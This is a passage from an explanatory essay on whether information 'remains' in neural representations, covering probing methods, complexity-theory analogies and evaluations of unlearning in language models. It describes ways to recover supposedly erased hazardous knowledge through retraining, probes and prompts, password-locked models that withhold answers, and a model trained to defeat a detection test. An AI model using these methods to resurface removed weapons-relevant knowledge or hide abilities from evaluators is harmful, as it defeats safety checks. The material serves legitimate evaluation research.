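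A reputation for hardness can also discourage people and models from trying. Claude Mythos Preview at first did not work seriously on AES and wrote that "there's nothing easy to find". It made progress only after a researcher complained that models assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. In the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the idea behind the attack as infeasible, while another found a way to make it work.

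The evidence was much better for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of research had not lowered the exponent. In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch includes an unpublished draft from about two years earlier on why experts believed nobody could lower it. The first reason was that many people had tried, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting.

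*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. They had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed.

Vassilevska Williams later tested how close those failures had come by giving two publicly available Claude models a former student's notes on the approach and a 1982 paper containing an identity that works. Both models refuted a related conjecture in under half an hour, and with one more prompt they reached the result on 3SUM by known steps. Without the notes, the same models failed in all six attempts, and one concluded that no refutation existed along that route. A tester who had seen only those six failures might have thought the problem was much harder than it was.

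Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM is hard for some limited kinds of algorithm. For example, a method that can only compare weighted sums of up to three numbers with zero needs on the order of n² comparisons. The new algorithm gets around this limit by hashing the numbers and then using matrix multiplication to count triangles in a network. Proofs about erasers also cover only limited kinds of method. LEACE's theorem, for example, covers only linear probes.

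Still, the experts who took decades of failed attempts as evidence against a faster algorithm were almost right about 3SUM. Reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, even ignoring the new algorithm's overhead. Halving the steps would take a list of 2^1250 numbers. The failures were decent evidence that no large improvement was close, though poor evidence that the exponent was exactly 2. In a post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch suggests 1.5 as a new conjectured limit.

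Failed attempts are more informative when the people who made them report what they did. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Valsorda found the lattice result reassuring because AI companies had evidently been looking for attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the best they had found was purely theoretical. Claims that a network no longer holds a signal are usually tested much less. Avitan and colleagues, for example, tested their eraser with one type of probe.

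### Only one reader has to succeed

A high recovery cost deters many readers only if each of them has to pay it. Discovering the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in model usage, but Anthropic published the method with demonstration code, so later attackers need only the computing time to run it. If the signal is a fact, such as a private address or a hazardous recipe, later readers don't need even the computing time, because the first reader can post the fact online. A thousand people could also split the cost of a $100,000 recovery by paying $100 each.

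A method found for one target may also work on others. Computer scientists had connected 3SUM and a problem about shortest paths to many other problems through reductions, which are procedures for turning one problem into another, and they took these connections as a sign that all the problems were hard. A reduction is also an algorithm, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out, so the new method sped up many of the connected problems at once, including comparing tree-shaped data such as XML documents. If many developers use the same technique to hide signals in their models, a way around it could expose the signals in all of those models.

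Owners can limit the damage by using separate keys. If a hospital masks all its patients' embeddings with one secret key, a reader who finds that key can unmask everyone. With a separate random key for each patient, the reader has to search for each key separately. A flaw in the masking method would reduce the computation needed for every search, but each might still require too much, as with HAWK's larger keys.

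Separate keys do little to protect a language model with published weights, because everyone who downloads it gets the same copy. If one person extracts a fact, everyone can have it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can block a method of extraction after learning of it, but it can't take back what people have already extracted.

### Guessing after strict erasure

The four premises favour strict erasure only where developers can achieve it without too much damage to the model's usefulness. In the collapsed-lung example, it would make an X-ray detector much less accurate. Language models have a similar problem with facts that follow from other facts. If a capable reader could work out a hazardous recipe from ordinary chemistry, a model that retains the chemistry still carries information about the recipe. Strict erasure would have to remove some of the chemistry too. A developer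 might reasonably prefer to keep the chemistry and make the recipe hard to assemble.

Strict erasure doesn't stop people from guessing. If a model has no information about a four-digit PIN, there are still only 10,000 possibilities, and someone with unlimited attempts at the lock will find the right one after about 5,000 on average. A random 128-bit password is much harder to obtain, even from a model that still contains it in well-encrypted form. People looking for a secret will usually take the easiest route to it. Once extracting it from the model is harder than guessing it or looking it up elsewhere, neither strict erasure nor making extraction even harder adds much protection.

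Making a signal harder to extract protects it least when it is easy to guess, because a reader may be able to use the representation to check each guess. Suppose a model stores a lock's four-digit PIN only as the output of a one-way function. A reader can apply the function to all 10,000 PINs in a fraction of a second and see which output matches. After strict erasure, the reader can't use the model to check guesses and has to try PINs on the lock itself. If the lock stops accepting PINs after three wrong attempts, the chance of getting in is 3 in 10,000.

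## The case that presence alone means little

A representation fails the test of strict erasure if it carries any information about the signal, however hard that information is to use. Some researchers think this standard is so easy to fail that failing it means little. By the same standard, the number 1591 contains its prime factors, 43 and 37, because it fully determines them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this example, which comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Most people could confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could name the factors from the product alone. Knowing that 1591 contains its factors doesn't help anyone find them, and knowing that a model still contains a signal may be just as little help in extracting it.

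### Grammar in sentences and embeddings

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that mutual information can reveal very little about what a model has learned. They studied BERT, which turns each word of a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Researchers had trained many probes to predict grammar from these embeddings, such as whether "love" is the subject, as in "love is blind", or the object, as in "greed can blind love". A good score seemed to show that BERT had learned grammar.

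Let X be the sentence, R its embeddings and T a grammatical label. BERT computes R from X alone, so the data-processing inequality gives I(R;T) ≤ I(X;T). If no two sentences have the same embeddings, some function turns R back into X, so I(X;T) ≤ I(R;T) as well. Therefore

I(R;T) = I(X;T).

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that embeddings are unique and ignored rounding. (Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for decoder-only models.) Under these assumptions, the embeddings hold exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. This result doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights that keeps sentences distinct. A researcher who used mutual information to measure how much grammar BERT had learned would get the same answer for that untrained network.

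Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve this problem. Pimentel and colleagues compared the information in a word's embedding with the information in the word alone, W. With perfect probes, the difference is I(X;T|W), which is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the word's grammatical role. That is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any network that loses no information about the sentence.

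Their experiments, which used imperfect probes, did find differences. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from a multilingual version of BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a single embedding whatever its context. In English, where the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, the fastText probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.23. In Turkish, the BERT probe left more uncertainty than the fastText probe, 0.36 bits compared with 0.23. BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages.

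BERT's embeddings identify the word, so they cannot hold less information than fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the apparent shortfall to the difficulty of finding the best predictor with a limited training set. The probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the embeddings were to learn from, which mutual information does not reflect. Pimentel and colleagues urged other researchers to define this "ease of extraction" rigorously but did not attempt it themselves.

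### Three boxes for a logic puzzle

Hewitt illustrates the problem with three imaginary boxes that take in 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle has variables that can be 1 or 0 and a list of conditions such as "x is 1, or y is 0, or z is 1". A solution satisfies every condition. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but even after the advances of 2026 no known method quickly finds one for every puzzle.

The "gold" box prints a solution whenever one exists. The "unk" box does the same but prints the words "blep" and "fren" in place of the digits. Its builder flipped a coin to decide which word means 1. The "id" box prints a different whole number for each puzzle, with no other pattern.

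| Box | Mutual information between output and solution | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The maximum | Copy the output |
| Unk | The maximum | Try both translations and check each against the puzzle |
| Id | The maximum | Look up which puzzle has that number, then solve it |

Hewitt concludes that the unk box contains knowledge of the solutions and the id box does not, because a system knows "exactly what it makes easier to predict". The id box preserves everything about the puzzle, but its reader still has to do all the work of solving it.

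Counting only what the output adds for a reader who already has the puzzle doesn't fix the measure. The puzzle alone determines the solution, so the conditional mutual information is zero for all three boxes, including the gold one. Without a limit on computation, the measure gives all three boxes either full credit or none.

The maximum in the id box's row also depends on the numbering being fixed and known. If the builder had assigned the numbers at random and destroyed the list, a single number would be independent of its puzzle, which is strict erasure. The claim that information is "still there" can therefore depend on a list that no reader has. If serial numbers are likewise treated as fixed and known, a hospital that released only a serial number for each chest X-ray would count as releasing every patient's chest-tube status.

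### When the decoder does all the work

Philosophers of mind have debated a similar puzzle about waterfalls. Suppose Niagara Falls can start in any of n states. If the laws of physics are reversible, different starting states lead to different final states. We can label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with that position and its best move. Under these labels, the waterfall "plays chess". Under others, it factors numbers. John Searle and others concluded that a computation has no meaning until an observer gives it one, and that the mind therefore cannot simply be a computer.

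Aaronson responds by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need one program to turn a position into a starting state of the waterfall and another to turn the final state into a move. Under any reasonable encoding, those programs would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall doesn't help to play chess, however an observer labels its states.

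Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they ask which problems are the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time. They compare problems using reductions, which solve one problem with the help of a solver for another. If a reduction may use polynomial time, it can solve the problem without the solver, so every problem would count as the hardest. Theorists therefore allow only weaker reductions, such as programs with very little memory. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence between two computations is empty unless someone can demonstrate it with a method too weak to solve the problems by itself.

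The same reasoning suggests testing for presence by checking whether a similar decoder could recover the signal equally well without the representation. The id box fails this test, and the gold and unk boxes pass. A probe that could parse a sentence from its words alone would likewise give little evidence about what BERT had learned.

This test also limits the case against presence. If somebody recovers a stranger's private address from a model's weights after a year of computing, the information came from the weights, because a year of computing without them would have produced only a guess. The same is true of an encrypted file. Presence means least when readers could derive the signal from material they already have, such as a word's part of speech from its sentence or a recipe from ordinary chemistry. For an arbitrary fact, the case against presence has to rely on recovery being too difficult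 for anyone to carry out.

### Burned books and black holes

A burned book is an extreme example of information that is present but hard to extract. If the laws of physics are reversible, two different books that burn in otherwise identical conditions cannot leave exactly the same smoke, ash, heat and light, so everything left over, taken together, still determines the text. To read it, someone would have to measure the remains almost particle by particle, including light that has already left the Earth, and then compute the fire in reverse.

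By this standard, nobody has ever strictly erased anything, because wiping a disk also passes information to its surroundings. This is another reason a claim of strict erasure has to specify what the reader can obtain. A reader who has the ashes but not the smoke or light might have no information about the text, and the erasure would then be strict for that reader.

Physicists studying black holes have argued about whether information that nobody can decode is there in any meaningful sense. A black hole slowly evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation. If the process is reversible, the radiation eventually carries all the information about what fell in. Almheiri, Marolf, Polchinski and Sully described an observer who collects the radiation of an old black hole, decodes part of it and then jumps in. They argued that being able to do this conflicts with the standard view that someone falling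 in would notice nothing special at the black hole's edge.

Harlow and Hayden (2013), in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, replied that the observer would almost certainly not finish decoding before the black hole evaporated. The simplest kind of black hole, with radiation that holds n bits, evaporates in a time roughly proportional to n^1.5. Harlow and Hayden conjecture that decoding takes time exponential in the black hole's remaining entropy. Aaronson's lecture notes *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) estimate that a black hole with the mass of the sun would take about 10^67 years to evaporate, and that decoding would take about 2^(10^67) years. The decoding estimate depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in a class called SZK take even quantum computers exponential time.

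Harlow and Hayden argue that whether information is there "is indeed related to its practical accessibility", anticipating the objection that it is still there even if the observer can't decode it. They propose that a physical theory need not treat two measurements as independent facts if no single observer has enough time and memory to access both.

This is the strongest version of the case against presence, but it applies only to the observer who falls into the black hole. Harlow and Hayden also describe a distant observer with enough time and memory to measure the radiation, and for that observer the information survives. The falling observer has a deadline set by physics, whereas someone with a copy of a model's weights can wait for better methods.

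### Testing what the probe can do alone

Researchers who study language models have tried to define presence so that it depends on what a network has done to its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first test how much a probe can achieve without help from the network's knowledge of grammar. They introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used, which gives each word a random part of speech that a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

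| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

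Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also point out that the ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label it has seen for a word and guesses the most common label for words it hasn't seen. Such a control task tests only one simple way of succeeding without the network's help.

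*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted another test. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5 percent on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although an earlier experiment in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. But a representation can help, because the random label depends on the word and the representation identifies the word.

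A control can randomise the representation instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two methods are equivalent. Researchers still use control tasks, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a check on high probe scores.

More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a patch, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patches from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To test for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes still did better than their controls, by an average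 of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone cannot explain their success.

These controls guard against finding a signal that the network did little to provide. Someone checking whether an eraser worked has more reason to worry about missing a signal that remains. Choosing the most selective probe could make that mistake more likely, because selective probes tend to be weak. Memorising is also less of a danger when a probe is tested on new patients, because memorising which patients in the training set have chest tubes doesn't help it make predictions about the new ones.

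### Measuring what the representation adds

Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to a baseline, which is closer to the test that the waterfall fails. If the baseline is the puzzle and the reader is too weak to solve it, the gold and unk boxes add a lot and the id box adds nothing. This agrees with Hewitt's conclusion.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied this method to language models, with each model's input layer as the baseline. By simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the baseline, and its second layer had 0.16 bits more. When the probe could use the baseline and the layer together, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between the layers fell by half.

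In RoBERTa, a deeper model, conditional probing showed that only the part-of-speech information already available from the word itself faded in the later layers. Information derived from the rest of the sentence remained usable much deeper into the network. Simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information in general fades in the later layers.

Conditional probing restores a useful notion of presence, but what counts as present depends on the reader. Suppose a reader can only test possible solutions one by one, at a billion per second. A puzzle with 30 variables has about a billion possible solutions, so the gold box saves this reader about a second. With 100 variables, trying them all would take 40 trillion years, so the box provides a solution the reader could never have found. If the reader then installs ordinary puzzle-solving software, which easily solves many puzzles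 of this size, the box again adds little, even though the box and its output haven't changed.

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct class of readers. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the representation stores the signal, and say that researchers should make it for reasons outside the theory. If the class is too strong, its readers can solve the puzzle without the gold box, so the box appears to add nothing. A class that is too weak misses signals that real readers could recover, as linear probes do in the two-coin example.

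The answer can also change when somebody invents a better decoder. Hewitt suggests that we could either accept that the information in a network depends partly on the people trying to read it, or say that the decoder existed before anyone discovered it, so the information was there all along. The second view suits someone who has to protect a secret for decades, because it counts methods that nobody has found yet. It also makes a signal's absence much harder to show.

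### Whether the model uses the signal

A network can hold information that has no effect on what it does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore asks for more than a successful probe. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
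- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong for a particular input.

To test for information, a researcher checks whether a probe can predict the property well from an activation. To test for use, the researcher edits the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the network then performs its task worse, it was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits the activation so that the probes' predictions move closer to the truth. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the property.

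Harding describes a version of BERT that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. A probe that only detected the part of speech somewhere in the network could not show whether this explanation is correct.

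These criteria give "presence" a clear meaning for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour, such as a company checking whether its hiring model takes gender into account. But they apply only to a particular task and input. The hazardous fact in Roger's thought experiment would pass the test for use only on prompts that contain the password. Hewitt makes the related point that information a model doesn't currently use can matter because other people may adapt the model or build it into a larger system.

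Harding also has to decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for how later layers read an activation. If the later layers are linear, the probes should be linear too. For more complicated networks, Harding calls the choice an open problem. On this view, control tasks help by ruling out probes that could memorise, assuming that later layers don't work by memorising. Even after the probes are chosen, presence is a matter of degree, and Harding says the threshold for calling something a representation should depend on what we want to explain.

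Tests of whether a network uses a signal can be as empty as the waterfall argument if the decoder is too powerful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers first choose an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value from a different input, translate the result back into activations and let the network continue. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the network appears to be using that algorithm.

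Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map makes the two match perfectly. They also found such maps in practice, including for the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with the right name. Language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100 percent of the tests, even though they cannot do the task. As a model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so trained and untrained networks differed in how complicated the map had to be.

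Requiring the map to be linear avoids this problem but can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that, without that requirement, researchers have no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

The purpose of the test can narrow the choice of decoder. For a claim about a model's own behaviour, the decoder should be no more powerful than the model's remaining layers, which researchers can inspect. For a claim about what outsiders can recover, it should match the outsiders' computers, data and skill. A hospital that shares embeddings with five partner sites can find out roughly what those sites can do, but a developer who publishes a model's weights has to guess what people will be able to do years from now.

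## Whether a model made to forget still holds the fact

Developers use unlearning to stop a trained model from giving out certain knowledge, such as a private address or the steps for making a weapon. To find out whether the model still holds a fact, a tester needs a measure that differs between a model that knows the fact and one that never did. The mutual information between a model's activations and the right answers is the same for both, so it can't be used for this test.

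### A question already determines its answer

Let C be a question drawn at random from a list of factual questions, S its correct answer and R the activations that a model computes from C. "In what year did the World Health Organization begin?" has one correct answer, so C determines S. If the model gives different activations for different questions, R determines C and therefore S as well, so

I(R;S) = H(S).

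If a model's activations differ for each of ten equally likely questions with ten different answers, they carry 3.3 bits of information about the answers. The activations of a network with random weights carry just as much, because someone with an answer key could match each set of activations to its question and look up the answer. Pimentel and colleagues make a similar argument about grammar.

Conditioning on the question doesn't help, because the question determines the correct answer. The conditional mutual information I(R;S|C) is therefore zero for every model, including one that answers everything correctly.

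One solution is to look at the weights and treat the fact as random. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose a coin flip had decided which year appeared throughout the training data, and call the result Y. Training produces weights θ, and an unlearning method U changes them to U(θ). The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

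I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

The weights can still vary by chance from one training run to the next, but not in a way that depends on the year. This definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data. A model that holds some general information about history can rule out 1648 without holding any about this organisation.

Training a large model many times to measure how much information its weights carry about a fact is too expensive, but many independent facts in one model can stand in for many training runs. If each fact is equally likely to take either of two values, and a method that reads the weights gets 90 percent of them right, the weights carry at least 0.53 bits per fact on average.

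Another solution is to compare the unlearned model with a baseline model, which had the same training except for the material to be forgotten. If recovering the knowledge takes as much data and computation from the unlearned model as from the baseline, an attacker gains no advantage by starting with the unlearned model. This comparison also works for skills, such as reading Korean, that have no single random answer. It is weaker evidence than a proof of strict erasure, because the unlearned model might still hold the knowledge in a form that the chosen recovery method cannot use.

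### Retraining on some facts to bring back others

A simple test is to retrain an unlearned model on the removed facts and see how quickly it learns to state them again, but the retraining itself teaches the facts. Deeb and Roger avoid this by dividing the removed facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. They retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second. If it can again state the facts in the second group, the information must still have been in the weights.

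They used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Years:** when major events of the twentieth century took place.
- **MMLU:** a broad benchmark of exam questions.
- **WMDP:** questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with fewer overlaps than in the original benchmark.
- **Random birthdays:** invented names with random years of birth.

The model, Llama 3 8B, had learned the first three kinds of fact in its original training. The researchers taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small dataset. They then applied an unlearning method to five groups of 157 questions, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact in every format, not only the one used for unlearning.

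Deeb and Roger tested three main methods. Gradient difference trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at predicting other text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction and keeps other activations close to their original values. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. The main results cover settings that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

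For the three sets of facts from the original training, retraining restored at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time. If the original model scores 70 percent, for example, a model that only guesses already has a recovery rate of 36 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent then corresponds to a score of about 62 percent, which is 81 percent of the way from guessing to the original score.

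A reviewer noticed that the first version of the birthday dataset gave some names two different birthdays. When the researchers fixed this and repeated the experiment, retraining no longer recovered the held-out birthdays, so unlearning appeared to have removed them. A further experiment makes this result more convincing by showing that the test can detect hidden birthdays. The researchers taught the birthdays to some of the model's layers and tried to unlearn them by changing only the other layers, which left the original changes in place. Retraining then recovered the birthdays.

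The birthdays fit the definition best, because a random process chose the answers. But they are a poor stand-in for the facts developers usually want to remove, which a model learns during pretraining. The birthdays were added by fine-tuning, which may make shallower changes that are easier to undo. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

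### A gap in the shape of the missing knowledge

One reader of this research objected that a model might relearn quickly even if nothing was left. If someone could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model, the removal might leave a gap that matches the missing knowledge, and the model could then relearn all of it with a little retraining on Harry Potter.

Roger replied that such a gap might not be safe either. For instance, if developers had replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker could notice the pattern and reverse the answers.

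The objection depends on whether the gap left by removing a fact reveals what the fact was. Suppose a model is made to forget the year the World Health Organization was founded, and the gap would look the same for 1948 and 1949. The gap might help the model relearn the year faster when taught it, but it can't explain why retraining on other events would bring back the right year. If the gap would look different for the two years, the weights still carry information about the year, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the method hasn't removed the fact. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust tests that reteach the removed facts themselves, but a much weaker reason to distrust tests that retrain on other facts, provided those facts are independent of the removed ones.

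### Unlearning that retraining reverses more slowly

Newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined the principal components of a model's activations, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of those changes. In their simplified linear analysis, T steps of retraining reverse a share of about

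1 − exp(−c σ² T)

of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along it and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore.

Minor component unlearning leaves the high-variance directions out of the unlearning objective so that training changes the others. On questions about the dates of historical events, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4 percent before unlearning. The unlearning method RMU lowered this to 33.0 percent, but retraining on other events brought it back to 64.3 percent. Minor component unlearning, combined with two earlier techniques, lowered the score to 25.9 percent, and retraining raised it only to 30.9 percent. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.1 to 63.8 percent. On biological weapons questions, the model unlearned with the same combination scored 26.4 percent after retraining, close to the 25 percent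 expected from guessing.

These scores are far from an 88 percent recovery, but the formula describes a signal that is harder to recover rather than strictly erased. With enough steps, the predicted recovery approaches 100 percent along any direction that has some variance. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the retraining signals along low-variance directions tend to cancel out, so even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore those directions. If that is right, the method would prevent recovery through this kind of retraining, though perhaps not by studying the weights in another way.

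### Looking for forgotten facts in the activations

Retraining changes the model, so some researchers prefer to search the unlearned model's activations instead. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* supports this approach with a theorem about the decoder, a model's last stage.

Let C now be the question together with any part of the answer written so far, let R be the activations just before the decoder, and let Z be the next token. S is the meaning of the correct response. The theorem concerns one direction in the space of activations. Let μ_S be the average position along it for responses with meaning S, and let τ² be the variance of the noise around that average. If moving along this direction raises the scores of all possible tokens equally, the output doesn't change, because only the differences between scores matter. Let ε be the most that any token's score departs from such an equal shift, per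 unit of movement. Then

I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

and

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

N(μ_S) is the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy as μ_S. Both bounds are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If ε is zero, the output gives no information about S given C, however much information the activations contain.

The two bounds do not compare like with like, because only the second is conditional on C. The network computes R from C, then draws Z at random using scores that depend only on R. Once a reader has C, neither R nor Z can add anything about S, so

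I(S;R|C) = I(S;Z|C) = 0.

This is true of every model, including one that always outputs the correct answer. The second bound is therefore an upper limit on a quantity that was already zero before unlearning.

The theorem's assumptions also conflict. The proof requires noise in R that is independent of C, but the paper defines R as a function of C alone. A model could meet the assumptions only if somebody added random noise to its activations.

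With that noise added, repeating the same steps without C repairs the comparison by proving, under the theorem's assumptions, that I(S;Z) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S). The two bounds then show that a decoder can hide information that the activations contain. But they still can't show that a model remembers a fact, because a baseline model's activations may also distinguish the questions and hence their answers.

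For each layer of the unlearned models, the researchers trained a new decoder on 80 percent of the questions about the forgotten material, then tested whether it could answer the rest correctly. In one example from a benchmark of news articles, three unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B got the year of a celebrity's stag party wrong, but a decoder at layer 28 gave the right year for all three. On the same benchmark, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles word for word, while the new decoders recovered much more from several layers.

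However, the researchers did not try the decoders on a model that had never learned the facts. This matters particularly for TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, where the model was supposed to forget 400 questions about 20 of them. A decoder trained on some questions about an author may be able to guess the answers to others. Because the authors are invented, the model knew nothing about them before fine-tuning, so that earlier version would have been an easy baseline.

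### Training a model against its probes

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also proposes a remedy called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains decoders to find the unwanted material at several layers and trains the model to make even the best of them fail. The model minimises

L_forget + α L_retain − β L_probe.

The first term penalises the model for producing the unwanted material, and the second penalises it for losing other abilities. L_probe is the average loss of the best decoders, so subtracting it rewards the model when those decoders do badly. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

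On the news articles, PARS withstood retraining better than the other methods tested. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forgotten material, it scored 26.8 for reproducing articles word for word and 45.3 for answering questions. SAM, an earlier method designed to resist retraining, scored 41.3 and 50.1. The PARS scores are 35 and 10 percent lower, not 61 and 19 percent lower as stated in the paper's text.

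On TOFU, the score for correct answers fell from 26.7 to 13.0, although the paper also claims perfect forgetting there. After retraining, the score rose to 20.4, the same as for negative preference optimisation (NPO), a simpler method that PARS builds on. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. The retraining on both benchmarks used some of the facts in the final test, so part of the recovery may be new learning. The results support the modest claim that PARS makes the material harder to recover on one of the two benchmarks.

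### Counting knowledge as erased when no prompt recovers it

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model is given a question with several possible answers, and the method records the activations at the last token of each. It first uses questions the model is known to answer correctly to find the average difference between the activations for right and wrong options. This difference defines a direction, and on a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along it counts as the one the model recognises.

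This approach avoids the problem that a question determines its answer, because a single direction is too simple to contain the answers to new questions. If the direction picks out the right options, most of the information needed to do so must come from the model. Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that picked the right option about 82 percent of the time.

The method still found the answers when models withheld them. It reached 93 percent on a model that other researchers had trained to answer properly only after a password, compared with about 30 percent on questions whose answers the model hadn't learned. After RMU, recognition on Gemma 2 9B fell from 85 percent to roughly the level for questions whose answers it had never learned, which Dingeto interprets as erasure.

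Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without any change to the weights, and as erased if none can. This criterion makes sense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where users can only send prompts. It is much less informative about a model with published weights, because anyone can retrain the model. Dingeto accepts that light retraining may bring back some of the knowledge.

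The criterion is hard to check even for users who can only send prompts. A tester who doesn't know the password in Roger's thought experiment would count the locked fact as erased. Deeb and Roger also cite earlier work in which hand-written prompts extracted harmful information from a model after RMU, although many automated attacks had failed. The recognition test has a similar weakness, since Dingeto trained a model that defeated the test while keeping its hidden abilities.

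### Auditing what remains after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. They measure information about whether a text belongs to the data that developers tried to remove, not about any particular fact. They divide this information into parts. "Residual knowledge" is what the original and unlearned activations share, and "unlearned knowledge" is what only the original activations provide. To estimate the shared part, they train a logistic probe on each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions.

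Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. On the TOFU benchmark, it left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while NPO left 0.26 bits and RMU left the least. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits.

That last figure cannot be the true mutual information. The text determines whether it belongs to the forgotten data, so activations that identify the text also determine whether it belongs, even in the retrained model. The figures make more sense as the information that logistic probes can use, with the retrained model as the baseline.

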